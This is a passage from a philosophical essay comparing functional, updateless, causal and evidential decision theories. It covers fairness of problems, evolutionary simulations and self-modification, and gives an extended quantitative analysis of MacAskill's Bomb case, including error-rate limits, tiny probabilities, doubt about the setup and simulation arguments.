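Anyone can invent a problem in which a given theory does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet and does well if a predictor rewards its followers and no one else. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems. A problem is fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to whether it expects her to take one box, whatever her reasons.

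They concede in a footnote that they can't yet make this definition precise. Suppose a game punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. The penalty depends only on what the player does, yet the game is plainly rigged against that agent. Greene's version of the restriction excludes problems whose rewards essentially refer to the agent's decision theory, just as we wouldn't blame a flu treatment for failing if someone had poisoned all the patients who received it. This excludes a demon who kills causal decision theorists, but it is less clear whether it excludes the game with the copy, where the penalty depends on an act.

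Schwarz doubts that there is any neutral way to complete the definition, because the theories differ on what "depends" means. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do best. A causal decision theorist will say that even Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can no longer affect. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). CDT gets the most utility causally, EDT gets the most evidentially, and FDT gets the most of whatever utility depends on one's algorithm. Since each theory wins by its own measure, winning is not an argument against the others.

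This seems correct, although one of Bentham's Bulldog's examples is doubtful. He claims that followers of EDT end up healthier on average in the smoking case because they are less likely to smoke. But adopting EDT does not affect whether someone has the lesion. If everyone follows EDT, everyone abstains, and those with the lesion still get cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point, observing that smoking and the lesion would not be correlated in a population of EDT agents.

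Schwarz also has a case in which FDT seems to do worse without anyone punishing its followers. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A CDT agent in his position stays childless and has a better life. Yudkowsky and Soares could call the case unfair because the outcome also depends on the father's behaviour, but the outcome of Newcomb's problem also depends on the predictor's. A defender could say that the FDT policy brings more of these men into existence, as they would wish. Whether FDT does better then depends on whether the average outcome includes men who were never born.

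### Letting the theories compete

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) hoped to settle the matter with computer simulations. Agents in a large population play a game many times. At the end of each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, removes 1%, and changes 0.1% to a random type. High earners are more likely to be copied, and low earners are more likely to be removed.

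Topper's simulation of the transparent boxes began with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half FDT, who played 100 rounds per generation. Box A held 1,000, box B held 10,000 or nothing, and the predictor was 99% accurate. By his formulas, an FDT agent earns an average of 9,910 a round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that the result after 200 generations was the same even when every agent started with CDT. He then ran six simulations with random payoffs and a random accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly took over in three of them, where the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time. When the predictor is too unreliable for the sums in the boxes, FDT agents also take both boxes, so they have no advantage.

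He also had 10,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always defected, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Each player received a signal of the other's type that was right 90% of the time, and the FDT agents cooperated only when it indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 a game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents, but they began to take over at around 65%.

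In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT agents. Topper acknowledges that his CDT agents were rather shallow here because he did not let them model one another.

These results are less informative than they look, because the program rewards a type for its average payoff, and the formulas for the transparent boxes already determine which type has the higher average. The simulation works out the consequences of the prior expected values but does not test whether they are the right standard. A similar program would favour people who pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, but someone who has seen the coin land tails still loses money by paying. Even in Topper's own simulation, the highest payoff in any round of the box game, 11,000, goes to a CDT agent whom the predictor has misread.

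Selection also depends on what an agent does, whatever its reasons. An agent with a hard-wired aversion to taking the smaller box would spread just as well as one that worked out what it would have committed to. Topper plausibly suggests that evolution may have made people trustworthy because others can partly read their intentions, but Schwarz points out that evolution could have done this by changing what people want. Someone who cares about her fellow prisoner has a reason to stay silent even under CDT, and someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission has a reason to refuse a blackmailer. For a world like ours, Schwarz would design a CDT agent who cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

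Reproductive success also doesn't show that a choice is good for the person who makes it. In Schwarz's example, the reluctant father has descendants but is miserable, while the childless man is happy.

### Rewriting oneself

The last argument concerns agents who can change their own decision rule. A CDT agent with this ability would use it to bind herself, but an FDT agent apparently would not. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an FDT agent would want to switch to CDT just long enough to pay the blackmailer. She wouldn't, because she would expect an agent willing to make that switch to attract more blackmail. As far as they know, FDT is "reflectively stable" in fair problems, meaning that its followers would never choose to replace it.

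Demski's definition helps explain why. If an agent already follows the policy with the highest expected value according to her prior, and she judges every proposed change by that same prior, she will not find an improvement. But this kind of stability is easy to achieve, since an agent whose only principle was never to alter her principles would have it too.

The case for updatelessness would be stronger if agents who began with other theories all chose to become updateless, but a CDT agent would go only part of the way. Greene quotes a version of Newcomb's problem by the philosopher James Joyce in which a psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you $1,000. The previous Friday, he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse. A CDT agent who could change her decision rule on the Thursday would become someone who refuses, since that would cause him to deposit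 the million. If her first chance came on the Saturday, she would keep her rule, because he would already have either deposited the money or not. So she would choose to honour unmade commitments when the prediction was still to come, but would continue to treat earlier predictions as CDT does. By CDT's standards, someone who first hears of the psychologist on the Monday has no reason to change her rule before taking the $1,000.

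## How can a one-in-a-trillion-trillion error settle what to do?

In the cases so far, people who honoured a commitment they never made have mostly lost money. In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the person who does so dies.

You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. You can see a live bomb in Left, and if you take that box, it will go off and you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) times. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and nobody will ever predict another of your actions.

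Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100 and live, but an FDT agent takes Left. The simulation ran her own decision procedure, so when she imagines choosing Left, she also imagines that the predictor forecast Left and left the box empty, which would cost her nothing. She reasons this way even though she can see the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will sometimes weigh her options by imagining worlds in which she would have seen something else. MacAskill finds the result far less plausible than the worst advice that CDT or EDT gives.

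### What did the predictor forecast?

Wei Dai pointed out in a comment under MacAskill's post that the story leaves out what the simulated person saw in Left. Suppose that person saw no bomb there. Left was free and Right cost $100, so the simulated person took Left, and the predictor should have put no bomb in the real Left box. If you see a bomb anyway, she has made her one mistake in 10²⁴, and her forecast did not depend on what you would do on seeing a bomb. Dai concludes that you should take Right and that UDT gives the same answer.

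The policy values support his view. Someone who takes Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb pays $100 only if the predictor errs, so her expected cost is 10⁻²² dollars. Someone who takes Left whatever she sees dies in that same rare case. Taking Right on seeing the bomb is therefore better at any error rate, as long as she would rather lose $100 than her life.

But if the simulated person saw a bomb, then what you would do on seeing a bomb determines whether you will find one, so a UDT agent takes Left.

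A third reading is the most literal, since MacAskill writes only that the predictor forecast which box you would choose. On this reading, someone who takes Left if it is empty and Right if Left holds a bomb will make either forecast come true. If the predictor forecasts Left, she leaves Left empty, and this person takes it. If she forecasts Right, she puts a bomb in Left, and this person takes Right. We therefore could not infer from even a perfect record whether this person finds a bomb. One of MacAskill's commenters complains of this circularity, which also arose with the transparent boxes. A kind predictor could always forecast Left for such a person, who would then keep her life and her $100 even though she was never willing to burn.

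Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (July 2026), repaired the case as Bomb\*. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor, Omega, forecast what you would do on seeing a bomb in Left. If he forecast that you would take Right, he put a bomb in Left. If he forecast that you would take Left, he left it empty. His error rate in this situation is one in 10²⁴. In this version, the Right box holds a glitter bomb, which will cover you and your living room and take hours to clean up. The last person in the universe would notice that mess, whereas she would have nowhere to spend $100.

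Omega also doesn't have to simulate anyone in Schmied's version, which removes a complication. In MacAskill's version, if the simulated person sees a bomb, then someone looking at a bomb might be the simulated person. Dai imagines how a selfish person would reason about this. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Dai thinks that humans plausibly do have such values, and that they may explain part of MacAskill's reaction. Someone replied that even this person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but noted that she could still say she had made no such commitment.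 (Another commenter suggests that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious being might itself be conscious. If so, dropping the word "simulation" would not remove the complication.)

### The limit on the error rate

From here on, assume that the predictor forecasts what the person would do on seeing a bomb. Let dying cost her D and taking Right cost her c, both in dollars, and let ε be the probability that the predictor is wrong about her. If Left is empty, she takes it at no cost, so her policy only has to specify what she does if she sees a bomb.

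If her policy is Left, the predictor usually leaves the box empty and she loses nothing. With probability ε she finds a bomb and dies:

Expected loss (Left) = (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × D = εD.

If her policy is Right, the predictor usually plants the bomb and she pays. With probability ε she finds Left empty and takes it:

Expected loss (Right) = (1 − ε) × c + ε × 0 = (1 − ε)c.

Left is the better policy when εD < (1 − ε)c, which rearranges to

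ε < c/(c + D).

D measures how she trades money against small risks of death. It is not the sum for which she would agree to die, since there may be no such sum. If D is $10 million, she would pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk. If c is $100, the limit on the error rate is then 1 in 100,001.

Suppose the predictor errs once in 1,000 times. The Left policy then costs $10,000 on average and the Right policy $99.90. The person's past self would have committed to Right, so an updateless agent who sees the bomb pays $100 like everyone else. An agent who asks what her past self would have committed to takes Left and burns only if the predictor is extraordinarily accurate.

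MacAskill's predictor has an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, so the Left policy costs 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average, while the Right policy costs almost exactly $100. Right becomes the better policy only if D is more than about $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. The past self could have undervalued her life by a factor of almost 10¹⁹ and Left would still be the better policy, provided she was right to believe the error rate.

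Schmied makes the same comparison in a story whose narrator has resolved to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. The narrator sees the bomb, panics, and works out that his past self would have faced a choice between a near-certainty of a few hours' cleaning and a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. He knows he was always the kind of utilitarian who would have taken the gamble, and after an hour of weeping and pacing he takes Left. Schmied adds that readers whose past selves would have chosen differently can imagine something less terrible in the box.

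### Why the limit is so strict

The hitchhiker should pay even if the driver is barely better than chance, whereas Left is the better policy in Bomb only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 times. The same formula gives both limits. Let G be how much better off the policy with the sacrifice leaves the agent, compared with its rival, if the predictor reads her correctly under either policy. Let H be how much worse off it leaves her if the predictor misreads her under either. The policy with the sacrifice wins when (1 − ε)G > εH, or

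ε < G/(G + H).

| Case | G | H | Limit on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.49975 |
| Box B filled if she would leave A on seeing B empty | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.49975 |
| Counterfactual mugging, averaged over the coin | $4,950 | $5,050 | 0.495 |
| Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 0.001 |
| Bomb, with D at $10 million | $100 | $10,000,000 | about 0.00001 |

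If the traveller is a payer, a correct reading saves her life and a mistaken one leads to her death, so G and H are nearly equal and the limit is close to one half. In Bomb, by contrast, a correct reading saves $100 and a mistaken one leads to a death.

The limit on the error rate depends on how much the agent stands to gain from a correct prediction compared with what she gives up after a mistaken one. In Bomb, she gains $100 in the first case and gives up her life in the second, so MacAskill needed a tiny error rate to get his result. The strict limit doesn't come from the fact that she makes her sacrifice only when the predictor is wrong. The same is true of the agent in the table's second row, who finds box B empty and leaves the $1,000 behind, and her limit is almost one half. If the predictor in Bomb were as fallible as a human, the updateless agent would take Right, and the case would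 be no objection to updateless choice.

### Two jobs for one number

If MacAskill's predictor never erred, someone who would take Left on seeing a bomb would never see one, so it would be a contradiction to say that she sees the bomb and takes Left. We could still ask whether she ought to take Left, but we would be asking about an act that the story rules out. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's draft, argues that anyone using a case like Bomb must either allow the predictor some chance of failure or address the problem of how to evaluate logically impossible decisions. An error rate of 10⁻²⁴ avoids the contradiction because it makes it possible for someone to see the bomb, take Left and burn.

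But the same error rate gives her death almost no weight when the policies are ranked. Demski compares the critic to a gambler who accepts a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet doesn't look so rational now. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) makes the same point by counting cases. In all but one of 10²⁴ cases, the person who would take Left lives and pays nothing. The paper also quotes Vaniver, another defender of FDT, who likens the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

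Counting cases is not enough to defend the Left policy, though, because the stakes matter as well as the odds. If the predictor erred once in 1,000 times, 999 out of 1,000 people with the Left policy would also walk away free, and it would still be a bad policy. The comparisons are also incomplete because the gambler and the passengers have no choice left to make when they learn their luck, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right. Whether the earlier odds should count for anything at that point is a separate question.

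One commenter on the *Defense* goes further and argues that we shouldn't assume the scene in front of the boxes is real. A person has a definite response to seeing a bomb even if she never sees one, and the predictor can consult that response. So if her policy is Left, the scene is almost entirely a figment of the predictor's imagination. Another commenter finds this incoherent, because whatever is happening to me is real by definition. The first view would have some merit if the predictor were perfect, since the only person who could see a bomb and take Left would then be one in the predictor's model. But MacAskill's predictor can err, so a few of the people who would take Left really do find a bomb and burn, and MacAskill is asking about one of them.

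### Refusing every risk

Not everyone will accept the calculation's assumption that a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death is exactly 10⁻²⁴ times as bad as death. Another of MacAskill's commenters imagines a button that pays you $100 but has a one-in-10²⁴ chance of burning you to death. The commenter expects that most people wouldn't press it, and concludes that Bomb exploits a general bias about horrible but very unlikely outcomes. On this view, a fairer test would replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps make the predictor less accurate. The limit on the error rate would then be 1 in 11, so a predictor who erred once in 100 times would be accurate enough. Even so, someone who sees the fine and takes Left pays $900 more than she had to. That still looks odd, so the bias can't be the only reason Left seems wrong.

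Pressing the button is almost the same gamble as adopting the Left policy in advance, so anyone who would never accept any added risk of death for money should refuse both. No finite D describes such a person, and she takes Right whenever the error rate is above zero.

But she also has to refuse most of ordinary life. Tomi Francis's *Summary*, a short guide to a paper on tiny probabilities, gives the example of walking to the shops. A car might kill you on the way, but it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper. The risk in Bomb is far smaller than any risk we notice. Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) reports that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day at 1 in 10,000. At that rate, he runs a risk of 10⁻²⁴ in less than a millionth of a billionth of a second. So in Schmied's version, someone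 who cares only about staying alive may have to choose the Left policy, because if spending hours cleaning up glitter is even slightly more dangerous than what she would otherwise have been doing, the extra danger will exceed 10⁻²⁴.

Refusing every risk also breaks Continuity, one of the axioms from which mathematicians derive the rule of maximising expected utility. Suppose you prefer living with the $100 to living without it, and living without it to burning. Continuity then requires you to prefer some gamble between keeping the $100 and burning, with a chance of burning above zero, to living without the $100. Someone who refuses every risk will accept no such gamble. Kosonen shows how to exploit one kind of agent who breaks this axiom, and someone who refuses every risk looks easy to exploit too. Anyone who could expose her to a tiny risk of death, and then offer to remove it, could charge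 her everything she owns.

Milder caution hardly changes the result. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which a risk-averse agent gives extra weight to worse outcomes. The agent applies a function *r* to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², for example, a small chance of the worst outcome counts about double. The expected loss from the Left policy then rises from εD to about 2εD. The limit falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 200,000, which is far above 10⁻²⁴, so this agent still chooses Left.

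### Harms without a limit

One could also object that some harms are bad enough to matter even at odds of 10⁻²⁴. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome can be, then for any error rate above zero, the predictor could put something in Left that would make Right the better policy. But that doesn't show that one person burning to death is bad enough at this error rate. If each death counts as a $10 million loss and the losses simply add up, a bomb would have to kill about 10¹⁹ people, more than a billion times the population of the Earth, before a 10⁻²⁴ chance of it outweighed $100.

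If badness has a limit, F, Left is the better policy whenever ε is below c/(c + F), whatever is in the box. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical that such a limit exists, because each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem any less bad than the one before. Kosonen describes a coin toss in which heads creates a large number of unhappy lives and tails gives one person a lollipop. If badness has a limit and the unhappy lives already come close to it, it could be better to add many more of them on heads to give a second lollipop on tails.

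Doing without a limit has its own price. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. You accept, and he makes the same kind of offer again. Each swap looks like a bargain, but after 50,000 of them your ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night. They show that any theory of how to value gambles must have one of three unattractive features:

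- It is reckless, and gives up any sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough.
- It is timid, and sometimes turns down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It is non-transitive, so that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

The same choice arises for harms. A person who is reckless about suffering would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of suffering for sufficiently longer. She would pay for Right at an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ if the possible harm from Left were great enough. But she is also easy to exploit. Kosonen discusses a stranger who promises you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a little money. You don't believe him, but if your utilities have no upper limit and he keeps raising the offer, at some point you ought to pay.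 Threats would work just as well if your utilities have no lower limit.

Some philosophers accept this. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that a tiny probability of arbitrarily large moral value can be better than a guarantee of a modest amount, because the alternatives to accepting this are worse. A forum *Summary* of his paper gives the example of donating $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria or to research that has a tiny probability of leading to astronomically many blissful lives. According to Wilkinson, one drawback of refusing the gamble is that our rankings must depend on remote events that we cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas explain that this can happen when value has a limit, because how much a new harm or benefit counts then depends on how close the world already is to that limit, and so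 on what has happened elsewhere. If the person in Bomb judged the world as a whole in this way, her judgment of how bad it would be for her to burn might depend on how much people suffered in ancient Egypt.

According to a forum *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks sceptics about fanaticism should prefer a middle position called "permissivism", on which a person's preferences can be incomplete in a way that is neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. If a past self had such preferences and the box threatened something vast enough, she might have preferred neither policy to the other. There would then be no answer to the question of what she would have committed to.

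### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people would rather leave a chance like 10⁻²⁴ out of the calculation. Kosonen collects several proposals for how small a probability must be before we may ignore it. Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because he thought reasonable people do not worry about dying on a given day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. The error rate in MacAskill's example is far below all of these. A past self who followed any of these rules would treat the Left policy as free and the Right policy as costing $100, so she would choose Left.

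At 10⁻²⁴, expected value and Buffon's rule give the same verdict, but they can disagree when the predictor is less accurate. Suppose the predictor errs once in 20,000 times and D is still $10 million. The Left policy then has an expected loss of $500, compared with about $100 for Right. Under Buffon's rule, however, the risk of death counts as zero, so Left is still the choice. If a million people followed the rule, about 50 would burn. Kosonen makes a similar point about firing a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, where the bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but will probably hit somebody. She also objects that no threshold rules out only the bad gambles, since a gamble just above the line is hardly less objectionable than one just below it.

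These rules support Left only if the person applies them before she looks. Once she has seen the bomb, taking Left will certainly kill her, so she has no small probability to ignore. Even beforehand, her chance of finding a bomb is negligible only if she would take Left, since she is almost certain to find one if she would take Right.

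## Should the person who sees the bomb still believe the stated error rate?

All of these calculations assume that the predictor's stated error rate is correct. But someone who would take Left on seeing a bomb should almost never see one. If she does, she has reason to wonder whether the figure of 10⁻²⁴ is right, whether it applies to her, and whether her other beliefs about the boxes are true. As before, dying costs her D = $10 million and taking Right costs c = $100, so Left is the better policy only if someone with that policy has less than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a bomb.

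### Whose errors does the rate count?

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* gives the predictor a failure rate of one in a trillion trillion but doesn't specify what the rate measures. It could be an average over all the agents the predictor has dealt with, a theoretical figure worked out from how the predictor operates and an assumed mix of agents, or an upper limit that holds for every agent, whatever she is disposed to do. To rank the policies, we need to know how likely the predictor is to be wrong about someone who would take Left, and only the upper limit guarantees that this chance is tiny.

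Suppose the stated error rate is an average over all agents, and only one agent in 10²⁰ would take Left on seeing a bomb. The predictor could misread one in 10,000 of these agents and nobody else, and the average would still be 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻²⁴. The Left policy would then have an expected loss of 10⁻⁴ × $10 million = $1,000, compared with about $100 for Right, so Right would be the better policy. Even if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rate is an average of this kind, the Left policy has an expected loss of about $100, roughly the same as Right.

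However, this works only if people who would take Left are extraordinarily rare. An average error rate of 10⁻²⁴ allows the rate for them to exceed 1 in 100,000 only if they make up less than about one in 10¹⁹ of the agents. Roughly 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If the average covers all of them and just one would have taken Left, the predictor's error rate for that person is at most 10⁻¹³, and the Left policy costs her at most a ten-thousandth of a cent. The doubt is more serious if the average comes mainly from other kinds of agents. The sample might then include nobody who would take Left, and the average would put no limit on the error rate for such people.

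Nobody could have measured an error rate this low by testing humans. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻²⁴, a tester would need about 3 × 10²⁴ forecasts without a mistake, so everyone who has ever lived would have to face the boxes about 30 trillion times each.

Watching people at the boxes would also fail to reveal how often the predictor misreads people who would take Left despite a bomb. When the predictor correctly forecasts that someone would take Left, the box is empty, so nobody learns what she would have done if she had seen a bomb. An observer can recognise a mistake only when someone sees a bomb and takes Left. This depends on how common such people are as well as on how often the predictor misreads them, so a predictor that was very bad at recognising them could have no observed mistakes if they were rare. A tester could solve this by showing a convincing dummy bomb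 to everyone the predictor expects to take Left. About 300,000 correct forecasts in a row about people who would take Left despite a bomb would then be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate for them is below 1 in 100,000.

In MacAskill's original wording, the stated error rate can't be an upper limit for every agent, because someone who takes Right when Left is empty and Left when it holds a bomb will prove any forecast wrong. Schmied's version avoids this problem. In that version, Omega's failure rate applies "in this situation", which specifies the relevant situation but leaves unclear whether the rate is an average over everyone who might face it.

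### A story that may be false

One commenter tells MacAskill, "It is more probable that you are misinformed about the predictor," and recommends taking Right. On this view, a 10⁻²⁴ chance of predictor error is so small that almost any other explanation of the bomb is more likely. Perhaps there never was a predictor, and a murderer puts a bomb in every Left box with a note about forecasts.

Let q be the setup doubt, here the probability that the story is false and that there would be a bomb in Left whatever she was disposed to do. Then

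Expected loss (Left) = qD + (1 − q)εD ≈ qD,

Expected loss (Right) = qc + (1 − q)(1 − ε)c ≈ c.

Right becomes the better policy once q exceeds about c/D, or 1 in 100,000. If she was 99.99% sure of the story before she looked, q is 10⁻⁴, and the Left policy costs $1,000. Making the predictor a million times more accurate would not help, because nearly all the risk comes from q. I doubt anyone could be more than 99.999% sure of a story like this one, so I expect an updateless agent would pay the $100 in any real case that resembled Bomb.

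Only some doubts count towards q. Another of MacAskill's commenters would ignore the note, because "helpful" doesn't mean honest and the predictor is no longer around to question. Someone replies that the note adds nothing, since she can see the bomb for herself. A false note would matter only if it meant that the bomb had nothing to do with her disposition. If she suspects that the bomb is a dummy, she has a reason to take Left, but after seeing it she would have to be more than 99.999% sure that it was a dummy before she risked her life to save $100.

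So far q is the doubt she had before looking. Her doubt after looking can be very different. If she was certain to take Left, she sees a bomb only if the story is false or the predictor has made a mistake. The probability that the story is false is then

q / (q + (1 − q)ε).

At q = 10⁻⁹ this is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, so she should be almost certain that the story is false.

| Setup doubt before looking | Expected loss of the Left policy | Better policy | Probability that the story is false, once a person certain to take Left sees a bomb |
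|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | $10,000 | Right | 1 − 10⁻²¹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 cent | Left | 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | Left | one half |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁷ dollars | Left | 10⁻⁶ |

In the second row, an updateless agent is almost certain that nobody forecast her choice and that the bomb would have been there regardless of her disposition. She still takes Left and burns, because she ranks the policies by the doubt she had before she looked, when the Left policy had an expected cost of one cent and the Right policy cost $100. I find this harder to accept than the original case, in which she could at least believe that her disposition usually kept people like her safe.

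It doesn't help her to add a clause to her policy that says "take Right if the story turns out to be false". Her only evidence that the story is false is the bomb, so she would take Right whenever she saw one, and the predictor would then almost always plant one. If she also found a receipt for a thousand identical bombs, she could add a clause about receipts without causing this problem, as long as the predictor was forecasting what she would do on seeing a bomb without a receipt.

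For a person who would take Right, the bomb is no evidence against the story, because the story leads her to expect one. So two people with the same earlier beliefs can look at the same bomb and reasonably disagree about whether the predictor ever existed, because they would choose differently.

### The bomb as evidence about oneself

Few people know for certain what they would do in front of a live bomb. Suppose that she was 99.9999% sure that she would take Left, and that she has no doubts about the story. If she is right about herself, the chance of a bomb was 10⁻²⁴. If she is wrong, a bomb was almost certain. So once she sees one, the probability that she will take Left is about

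10⁻²⁴ / (10⁻²⁴ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻¹⁸.

She had a one-in-a-million doubt about her own resolve, and it is now by far the best explanation of what she sees.

The result is less extreme if she also had some doubt about the story. With q at 10⁻⁹, there is about a 99.9% chance that she was wrong about herself, a 0.1% chance that the story is false, and a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the predictor made a mistake. She would still take Left if the story were false, so the probability that she takes Left is about one in 1,000.

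I think the person in front of the boxes still has a decision to make, even if she is almost certain that she will take Right. She expects to take Right because she expects her deliberation to end there, so she can't substitute that expectation for deliberating. Similarly, a hiker can be almost certain that she won't step off a cliff, but she still has to watch where she puts her feet, because her confidence depends on her doing so.

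She also can't use the bomb as an excuse to take Right. If she would respond to seeing a bomb by thinking, "This shows that I am going to take Right, so I may as well get on with it," then she has the Right policy, and a good predictor would have foreseen both the reasoning and the choice. She would find a bomb nearly every time and pay $100.

Schmied's narrator realises that the bomb means Omega expected him to take Right, and protests that he has just concluded the opposite. Later he lunges for the Right box and stops with his hand inches away. Even if he had been 99.9999% sure beforehand that he would take Left, he should have expected almost until the end to take Right. To get back to even odds, he would need evidence favouring Left by 10¹⁸ to one, and a feeling of resolve is much weaker evidence than that.

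This makes the Left policy less frightening to adopt. Almost everyone who resolves to take Left and then sees a bomb will back out, pay $100 and live, as they would have without the resolution. If a person's resolve would fail with probability *f*, her expected loss is *f*c + (1 − *f*)εD, which is below c whenever Left is the better policy. But this doesn't help the rare person who sees the bomb and does not back out.

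Doubt about her own reasoning might give her a different reason to take Right. A commenter under Schmied's post argues that nobody can be confident enough in a decision theory to justify taking Left. Let *t* be the probability that she ought to update. Taking Left loses about $10 million if she ought to update, and is the better policy by about $100 if she ought not to. She should then take Left only if *t* is below about 1 in 100,000, and no argument in decision theory deserves that much confidence. The weak point is the assumption that a loss under one theory and a gain under another can be measured on the same scale. An updateless agent would also say that her earlier self had the same doubts and would still have chosen Left, because CDT, too, recommends binding oneself to Left before the forecast.

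### Perhaps she is the simulation

The doubts so far either favour Right or don't affect the choice. But the suspicion that she is inside the predictor's simulation could give even an agent who updates a reason to take Left. Stuart Armstrong argues in a comment under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that if the predictor simulated her response to a bomb, then she is "almost certainly a simulation". Taking Left would then burn no real person, and it would cause the predictor to leave the real box empty. If she knows the predictor used some other method, Armstrong thinks she should take Right.

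Cooper and colleagues trace this kind of argument back to at least 2005 and apply it to Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or the simulation. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and costs her $1,000 if she is real. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. It remains better as long as the chance that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

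In Bomb, the answer depends on what she already expects to do. Assume that the simulated person always sees a bomb.

- If she expects to take Right, the real person will almost certainly see a bomb too, so she is equally likely to be either of them. As the simulation, she could save the real person $100 by switching to Left. As the real person, she would die. Switching is worse by about $5 million, so she sticks with Right.
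- If she expects to take Left, the real person sees a bomb only once in 10²⁴ times, so she is almost certainly the simulation, as Armstrong says. By switching to Right, she would cause the predictor to plant a bomb, and the real person, who would still take Left, would burn. She sticks with Left.

A CDT agent who thinks this way can consistently take Left, but if she starts out expecting to take Right, she will never find a reason to change. This agrees with a general result by Cooper and colleagues, who prove that if the predictor's response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, a CDT agent can always accept the policy with the highest prior expected value, given suitable beliefs about who she might be, though other policies may be acceptable too. They also show that if a tiny change in her policy can make the response jump, no reasonable set of such beliefs will always make the best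 policy acceptable.

But a predictor may not need to simulate anyone. The driver in the desert reads the traveller's face, and the traveller has no reason to think she might be an image in his head. Cooper and colleagues offer an answer that doesn't require the predictor's model of her to be conscious. Perhaps whether she should identify with something depends only on how it behaves or functions, so if the predictor's forecast will match her act, she might treat it as an exact copy of herself. I am not persuaded that this works for Bomb. The person in Bomb can see a bomb and is afraid of it, which is good evidence that she isn't a forecast written on a piece of paper, since a written forecast can't see or be afraid.

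FDT and UDT don't depend on this argument. As Cooper and colleagues point out, an agent who thinks she may be simulated believes that she controls either the forecast or the real act, but never both. An FDT agent chooses as if she controlled both, so she can be sure that she is the real person and still take Left. A commenter on Schmied's post writes that "assume you're simulated" is the only argument for taking the bomb that makes any sense to him. Schmied, who says he supports FDT, replies that the argument is good for building intuition but leaves open what to do, and why, if you really are the person in front of the bomb.

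### Caring only about oneself

The simulation argument also assumes that the simulated person cares what happens to the real one. Wei Dai's selfish person does not care, so she takes Right in case she is real.

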